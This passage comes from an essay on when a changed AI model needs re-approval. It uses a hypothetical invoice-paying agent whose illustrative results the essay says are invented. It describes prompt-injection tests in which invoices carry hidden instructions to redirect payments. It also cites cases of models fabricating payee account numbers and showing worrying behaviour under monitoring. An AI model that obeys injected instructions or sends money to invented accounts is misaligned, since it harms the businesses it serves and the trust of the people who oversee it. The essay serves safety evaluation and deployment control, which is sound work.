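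| Give a known fault a new result? | Yes: reading an invoice twice could mean paying it twice | No sound answer |
| Alter a limit on which the safety case relies? | Yes: the payment limit rises from zero to $500 | No |
| Require a new method of evaluation? | Yes: the old tests involve no payments | No, if the old tests can still tell the versions apart |

At a nuclear plant, one "yes" would require the regulator's approval. Here the analysis gives six, all because of the payment tool, and the maker can reach them in an afternoon without running the model. The new weights are harder to judge, even though they look like the more routine change. A nuclear engineer can check whether an accident is of a new type because the safety report lists the types already analysed. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a trained model can fail, so the maker can say only that it hasn't found a new type of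 failure in the weights yet.

The risk is realistic. Anthropic's pilot report mentions that one of Claude Opus 4's recurring errors was trying to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. Few people listing the possible failures of a language model would have thought of it.

The maker then tests Ledger with a simulated bank and 5,000 invoices that contain hidden instructions to change the payee. It has decided beforehand to accept results up to half a percentage point worse. The results in this example are invented.

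| Configuration | Hidden instructions obeyed |
|---|---|
| Release 2.0 | 10 (0.2%) |
| New weights, old prompt | 15 (0.3%) |
| Old weights, new prompt | 20 (0.4%) |
| New weights, new prompt | 55 (1.1%) |

Each change passes when tested alone, but the combination fails because the training rewarded Ledger for finishing without help and the prompt removed its main reason to stop and ask. The maker adds an instruction to ask staff whenever bank details change, then runs the old and new releases on 5,000 fresh invoices. Both releases obey the instruction on ten invoices, which is within the margin even after allowing for chance.

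Passing the test still doesn't settle the two questions about failures that nobody has listed, so the maker limits how much any failure could cost. Each clinic's bank accepts payments from Ledger only to accounts that staff have approved, up to a total of $2,000 a day, and a person checks the bank statement every week. A clinic can therefore lose at most $14,000 between checks. But the same fault could affect every customer at once, and 100 clinics could lose $1.4 million. The maker therefore starts with five clinics, which together could lose at most $70,000 in the first week.

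These limits cover only money. They would not stop Ledger from putting a patient's name in a payment reference, so the maker needs separate evidence for claims about privacy.

Finally, the maker gives the release a new identifier, keeps 2.0 working as a reference, and tells clinics which claim it has withdrawn and what replaces it. It also asks an outside tester to repeat the hidden-instruction test with different invoices. When release 2.2 changes only the weights, the maker will have to repeat the tests of the model, but the limit on losses will carry over without a new test because the bank enforces it.

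### Approving the version, the process or the limits

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, makes the best case for judging each version separately. Its conclusions rest largely on evidence about alignment, which is "very sensitive to the details of finetuning", so Anthropic expects to redo the analysis for any new training run that could plausibly change the result. This approach fits the experiments on fine-tuning but would be impractical for a product like Cursor's Composer, which can get new weights every five hours.

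Feng and colleagues argue for approving the updating process, because a well-designed rule can limit gradual decline without a separate review of each improvement. They admit that the two rules they designed to limit bad approvals can't do so indefinitely without a large loss in average performance. As a compromise, they suggest a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

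However, a process can have faults that its owner hasn't noticed. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Its check for badly designed training tasks caught many, but caught some only after the model had trained on them. An auditor who had approved the process a month earlier might well have missed these errors too.

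The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* comes close to the third position, that safety should depend less on the version and more on how people deploy it. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before using it widely as an agent inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. The institute still wants tests before release, but it would mainly emphasise staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

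Limits work well for Ledger because a bank can enforce them and money is easy to count. They work less well when a model needs broad access to be useful. Anthropic says Mythos Preview had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions the company considered, and that limits on access could not by themselves rule out any of the routes to harm. There is no equivalent of a spending cap for a model that can explain how to make a weapon, because nobody can take back the answer. In such cases, assessing each version is hard to avoid, even if it is slow.

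Evaluators could narrow the disagreement by running the full assessment on 300 updates that developers had classed as minor. If none had made anything materially worse, evaluators could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such updates do, which would support approving the process. If ten had, about one in thirty minor updates would be causing unnoticed harm, and the case for examining each version would be much stronger.

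Developers could also record whether they discovered each serious problem before or after release. If full assessments rarely reveal the problems that later appear in use, repeating them for every version is not worth the effort. The case for limits depends on how often models or attackers get around them and how long operators leave them in place. If a clinic raises Ledger's daily cap from $2,000 to $20,000 because the old one was inconvenient, its possible weekly loss rises to $140,000, even though the model has not changed. Companies hold most of these records, so the evaluators now working at Anthropic and OpenAI are best placed to collect them.
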